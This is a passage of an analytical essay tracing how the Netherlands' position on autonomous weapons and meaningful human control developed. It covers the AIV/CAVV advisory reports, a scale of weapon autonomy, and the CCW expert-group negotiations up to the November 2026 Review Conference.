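Even if commanders could foresee every change, some critics would still object to letting a machine make the final selection. Heyns had raised this possible objection in 2013. According to the AIV and the CAVV, he told the 2015 Geneva meeting that the law assumes a human decides whether to carry out a lawful attack. He therefore opposed weapons without meaningful human control even if they would save lives. PAX regards handing over the decision to kill as handing over morality itself, and believes this harms the dignity of the people attacked, the soldiers who use the weapon and the citizens in whose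 name they fight. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that people attacked by a machine cannot appeal to any humanity they share with the attacker.

The AIV and the CAVV answered that people in the wider loop make a considered decision to use the weapon against enemy units and objects. This makes the use of lethal force intentional, they argued, even though the weapon selects the individual target. They saw no serious ethical problem as long as people have meaningful control. They also pointed out that no rule of IHL limits lethal force to face-to-face encounters, and that armies have killed at a distance since antiquity.

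Heyns's own remarks at the same 2015 meeting partly support the view. He discussed the argument that when a weapon operates in a defined area for a limited time, the person who programmed it has already assessed military necessity and proportionality, and that this is a form of human control. According to the AIV and the CAVV, he saw this as a potentially useful interpretation of meaningful human control. He also said that armed forces can and should use autonomous weapons in armed conflict as long as the weapons remain tools under such control. He did not say that programmed limits are always enough, and he wanted states to develop the concept further.

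The disagreement seems to be about what a person must decide for a killing to respect human dignity. The Dutch answer succeeds if it is enough that somebody intended to attack enemy forces of a certain kind, but not if somebody must consider the particular people who will die. Much ordinary artillery fire would also fail that stricter test, since gunners rarely know who is in the position they are shelling. PAX could reply that gunners at least choose the position. The dignity objection is also much weaker for a munition that destroys an unattended radar than for a weapon that picks out people, and the Dutch definition covers both.

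D66 asked the ministers whether it is ethically justifiable for people to be killed without the direct intervention of another human. GroenLinks worried that a long targeting process would distance people from the violence so much that they would think less about its ethics. The ministers repeated that there is no ethical problem as long as people keep meaningful control, make a considered decision and remain liable for it. They added that "not problematic" does not mean "always good", and called for great restraint in using highly autonomous weapons and for a public debate about them.

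## The Dutch position in the UN weapons talks from 2017 to 2026

In Geneva the Netherlands had to say where in the targeting cycle people must control an autonomous weapon, and whether states need new law to secure that control. Its view of where control belongs has changed gradually since 2015, and it has reversed its position on new law.

### No new law, 2015 to 2021

In 2015 the AIV and the CAVV saw no need for new rules. They advised against a moratorium because much of the technology also has civilian uses, states had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and only five states supported one. The cabinet agreed with them in 2016.

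The number of supporters is a weak reason because it reflects the politics of 2015, and the lack of a definition is an odd reason to hold back, since states would have to negotiate to get one. The point about civilian technology is stronger, since a government can hardly halt research on image recognition because a missile might use it. But that is an argument against halting development, and much less against a rule on how armed forces may use a finished weapon.

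The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, began work in 2017. That year the Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a joint paper on Article 36 reviews, the legal checks of new weapons. In the *Statement of the Netherlands* (2019), the diplomat Reint Vogelaar told the group that the targeting process lets people make the judgements that IHL requires. He concluded that "the existing legal framework suffices". This conclusion followed from his view of control, since autonomy doesn't require a new treaty if planners can apply existing law before launch.

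Vogelaar wanted more states to review their weapons, consider meaningful human control in those reviews, and share the results. In the Netherlands, which he offered as an example, legal, medical, technical and operational experts examine each weapon, and the defence ministry tells parliament what they found about human control. Reviews cannot ensure human control on their own, because it also depends on how the weapon is used. Reviewers cannot know, for example, how large an area a commander will let the weapon search.

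Later in 2019 the CCW states endorsed eleven Guiding Principles, including that IHL applies to these weapons and that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The Dutch parliament went further that year, adopting a motion by Sven Koopmans of the liberal party VVD that called for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction, among which he counted autonomous weapons. In May 2021 Salima Belhaj of D66 proposed a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. A 2021 cabinet letter still placed humans in the wider loop.

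### The 2021 update

The government had asked for new advice in June 2020. In December 2021 the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV responded with an update subtitled *The importance of regulation and investment*. They now urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons and further regulation of semi-autonomous ones, for instance in a new protocol to the CCW. They presented this mainly as spelling out existing law, which already prohibits using a weapon that cannot apply distinction, proportionality and precaution and that no human controls.

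The AIV and CAVV now wanted it spelled out because many more states and armed groups were developing such weapons, and because companies would set the standards if governments did not. They also found the Guiding Principles too broad, with no core standard for human control. They still opposed a moratorium, although about 30 countries now wanted one, again citing the lack of an agreed definition and the difficulty of separating military work from civilian research. Their own proposed ban on developing fully autonomous weapons faces the same difficulties.

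The AIV and the CAVV stopped using the vocabulary of loops, which they said had not helped the international talks. They still argued that people should look beyond the moment of using the weapon, because several stages of targeting precede it, and that the more autonomous the weapon, the earlier people should exercise control. But the process they describe now starts much earlier. NATO's six phases begin with a military objective, whereas the new chain begins with the engineers who design the weapon and continues through the officials who buy it to the commanders and operators who use it.

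Extending human control back to the design stage makes sense for software, because a commander cannot correct a badly designed target description on the day of an attack. But engineers working years earlier cannot know whether civilians will be near the target. Involving people at the design stage does not answer PAX's objection about what happens after launch.

The list of possible criteria for regulation comes closer to answering it. The AIV and the CAVV would accept far-reaching autonomy only for a limited time, in a limited area and against clearly defined targets. They would restrict it where many civilians are present. Designers should make the weapon switch itself off if it operates longer or over a larger area than planned. Operators should be able to monitor it remotely so that they can intervene, especially when it may use lethal force. The two bodies still gave no figures, but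 they now asked for a means of intervention, which they had not done in the 2015 report.

They also adopted a scale of autonomy from the roboticist Noel Sharkey, as developed by Amoroso and Tamburrini:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The weapon suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The weapon selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The weapon selects and attacks while a person supervises and can abort.
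5. The weapon selects and attacks according to goals set at planning or activation, with no further human involvement.

The AIV and the CAVV call weapons at level 5 fully autonomous and regard them as incompatible with IHL. Level 5 fairly describes the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition whose attack nobody can halt, yet the update gives the Harpy as an example of a semi-autonomous weapon, which people may lawfully use under meaningful human control. The update also keeps the 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, including the clause that nobody can stop the attack.

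The update is consistent with the earlier position if "fully autonomous" covers only weapons that also learn or change their own rules, as it does in some passages of the update. The Harpy then remains lawful. But if the scale is taken literally, the two bodies advised the government to ban the kind of weapon they had defended six years earlier.

The AIV and the CAVV disagreed with the ICRC, which opposed any use of autonomous weapons against people. They thought such weapons could lawfully attack combatants in some situations where the risk to civilians was minimal. They also conceded, contrary to the summary of the 2015 report, that it is "quite possible" that nobody will be legally liable for a harmful outcome, because each person performed their own role properly. Spreading control over a longer chain can only make this more likely. They suggested that states consider accepting strict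 liability, which would make a state responsible for damage from technical faults even if it had done nothing wrong. This would require a new treaty.

### The government's reversal in 2022

The foreign and defence ministers, Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022), replied in June 2022. They accepted in full the recommendation to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons. In their letter they sorted states into four groups:

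- states that think existing law is adequate;
- states that want to clarify the law but will not yet commit to a ban or new obligations;
- states that want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest;
- states that want to ban a large number of them.

The ministers wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the states that wanted only clarification. The new policy placed it among those that want both a ban and regulation. What Vogelaar said in 2019 was closer to the view that existing law is adequate, so the Dutch position had moved further than the ministers acknowledged.

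The ministers saw that the effect of a ban would depend on its wording. It might cover the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, which they considered vital to national security, if it was too broad, and it would have no practical effect if it was too narrow. Critics had said roughly the latter about the government's rejection of fully autonomous weapons in 2016. The ministers also wanted to be free to study, with allies, fully autonomous weapons that potential adversaries might deploy or "may already have" deployed, so a ban on development would need an exception for this.

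Hoekstra and Ollongren called the advisers' criteria a good basis for regulation but declined to endorse a definition of meaningful human control. They argued that stopping a missile over the open sea calls for a different degree of control from fighting in a crowded city. They wrote that people can build control into various stages of a weapon's life cycle. The purpose was to preserve human judgement, because obligations under IHL fall on whoever plans, authorises or carries out an attack. The NGO Article 36 concludes from nearly the same premise that each attack needs a fresh judgement, but Hoekstra and Ollongren did not draw that conclusion.

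The government accepted other recommendations only in part. It would encourage states to review new weapons, but would not make them publish every result or pass national legislation on reviews. It noted that existing law on the subject did not include strict state liability, and promised to study the idea. It supported joint research and development within NATO and the EU, and wrote that the Dutch armed forces needed autonomous weapons in order to be adequately equipped. In 2016 it had planned to buy none that met its narrower definition.

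The ministers chose to keep working through the CCW, while some states and campaigners wanted to negotiate elsewhere, as states had done over landmines and cluster munitions. The ministers doubted that a treaty without the major military powers would be effective. But the CCW decides by consensus, so any of those powers can block a treaty there.

### What the Netherlands asked for in 2024

In its April 2024 *Submission in accordance with resolution 78/241*, the Dutch government defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select a target and apply force to it "without further human intervention". This definition dropped the earlier clause about an attack that nobody can stop. The Goalkeeper and the Patriot therefore fit it when they select and attack targets on their own, even if a person is supervising. A weapon also counts as autonomous if human input after activation is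 merely nominal, as when an operator presses a button whenever a light comes on.

The government asked for a binding instrument, preferably a CCW protocol, to prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can design, develop or use lawfully. It suggested three categories:

- weapons designed to attack civilians or civilian objects;
- weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering;
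- weapons whose effects a human cannot reasonably predict and control in the circumstances of use, possibly including any weapon that can change its own task, goal or rules of engagement without human approval.

IHL already forbids what the first two categories cover. The rule on prediction would go further than existing law, and it is close to the 2015 view that people lose control of a weapon when they can no longer predict what it will do. The Harpy's status is also clearer under this rule than under the 2021 update. A munition that attacks only enemy radars matching a fixed description cannot change its task. The proposed ban would therefore not cover it, whether or not anyone can recall it, as long as people can predict and control its effects in the area where they use it.

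All other autonomous weapons would need regulation. The Kingdom of the Netherlands listed measures that states could take, such as testing the weapon, training its users, and limiting the time, the area, and the type and number of targets. Another listed measure is that people stay aware of the situation in the area where the weapon operates. In 2015 the AIV and the CAVV resisted a stronger version of this demand. The government did not make the measure compulsory, and the list contains no general duty to keep a means of aborting an attack.

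The government now refers to the weapon's life cycle instead of the "wider loop", but it has kept the main idea that people can exercise the necessary control before launch, without anyone having to approve each target. It would now consider that control sufficient under a narrower range of conditions.

A year and a half later, ambassador Robert in den Bosch delivered the Kingdom of the Netherlands' statement, *UNGA 1C80*, to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. He acknowledged the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and called for clear, technology-neutral measures wherever existing law falls short. In 2019 the Dutch position had been that existing law was sufficient.

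### The ten-year forecast

The 2015 report looked mainly at the period up to October 2025. The AIV and the CAVV found only a few weapons then in service that nobody could stop after launch. By 2021 they described a rapid increase in the use of semi-autonomous weapons. Citing defence analysts, they reported that Azerbaijan had used two loitering munitions, the Harpy and the SkyStriker, against Armenian forces in 2020, and that Israel had operated swarms of AI-controlled drones in Gaza. According to a Reuters report of March 2026, carried by ThePrint, forces had also used AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Sudan. By September 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries were already using weapons that can select and attack targets without human involvement.

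In 2021, the AIV and CAVV still agreed with the forecast that no weapon would be able to apply IHL independently within ten years, and noted that existing weapons learned only to a limited degree. They had thought it unlikely that anyone would build a weapon that runs the whole targeting process, and none of these accounts describes one that sets its own military objective. Dutch ministers said in 2022 that adversaries may already have deployed fully autonomous weapons, but this does not refute that forecast, because by then the term "fully autonomous weapons" covered much more.

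The forecast that mattered most for the Dutch view was that people would still be able to predict what their weapons would do. That forecast is harder to check, because reports of a weapon's use in Ukraine or Gaza do not show what its commander knew before launch.

### A Dutch chair and a text by many states

In den Bosch chaired the GGE from 2024 to 2026. Its mandate, adopted in 2023 and quoted in United Nations (2025), was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From the second session of 2024, the group worked on a "rolling text", which In den Bosch had drafted from states' proposals and kept revising. He told the preparatory committee for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the outcome was not any single delegation's preferred result. It is therefore poor evidence of what the Dutch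 government wants, even though a Dutch ambassador drafted the text.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, describes a lethal autonomous weapon as an integrated system that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. The draft under discussion in March 2026 called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Reaching Critical Will, an organisation that monitors disarmament talks, reported that some participants had complained in January that earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. By the Dutch standard, the loss of this wording was serious because control before launch depends on predicting how the weapon will behave.

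The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and its likely effects in different circumstances, which restores at least part of what critics had found missing. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep a paragraph of the draft that included oversight by a "responsible chain of command".

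Much of this is compatible with the 2015 view. Before the adoption, Turkey put on record that the text should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits that a human has authorised beforehand. This is close to the position of the AIV and the CAVV. But Turkey was stating its own reading, and Russia argued that each state should decide what form control takes. The wording suited both of them as well as Austria, which wanted a treaty, so it does not settle whether the Dutch view is correct.

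In den Bosch clarified one point that bears directly on the Harpy. According to an automatic transcript by the United Nations, he recorded the understanding that a weapon falls outside the description if people have determined the specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. If people choose only a class of targets and the weapon works out which objects in it to attack, the description applies. The UN group thus distinguished approving a known set of targets from approving a type of target. This distinction tends to get lost in the Dutch argument when both are treated as human decisions. The description only determines which weapons the rules cover, so falling under it does not by itself make attacking a type of target unlawful.

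Several parties thought the result too weak. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, and Human Rights Watch (2026) named Russia and the United States among the states that had weakened the text. The ICRC (2026) had welcomed the August draft but wanted several further elements. In *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, published by a think tank in The Hague, Willemsen (2026) pointed out that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. This is a gap under the Dutch government's view that control begins with design.

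Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen called the agreement an important step in regulating these weapons.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The report left it to the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 to endorse the elements and decide how the group should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and warned that more discussion without one would solve nothing. Human Rights Watch reported that 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put support for a binding instrument at 98 states. Russia and the United States had opposed one earlier in the year.

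On 21 November the parties agreed to spend the next two years working on international rules (Nieuws.nl, *Landen gaan werken aan regels voor autonome wapens*, 2026). The group's new mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements, but the parties left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that diplomats had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had called on states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

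The talks could still end in the binding protocol that the Netherlands requested in 2024, or in a political declaration or code of conduct. Under the consensus rule, a single state that considers existing law sufficient, as the Netherlands did in 2019, can block a treaty.
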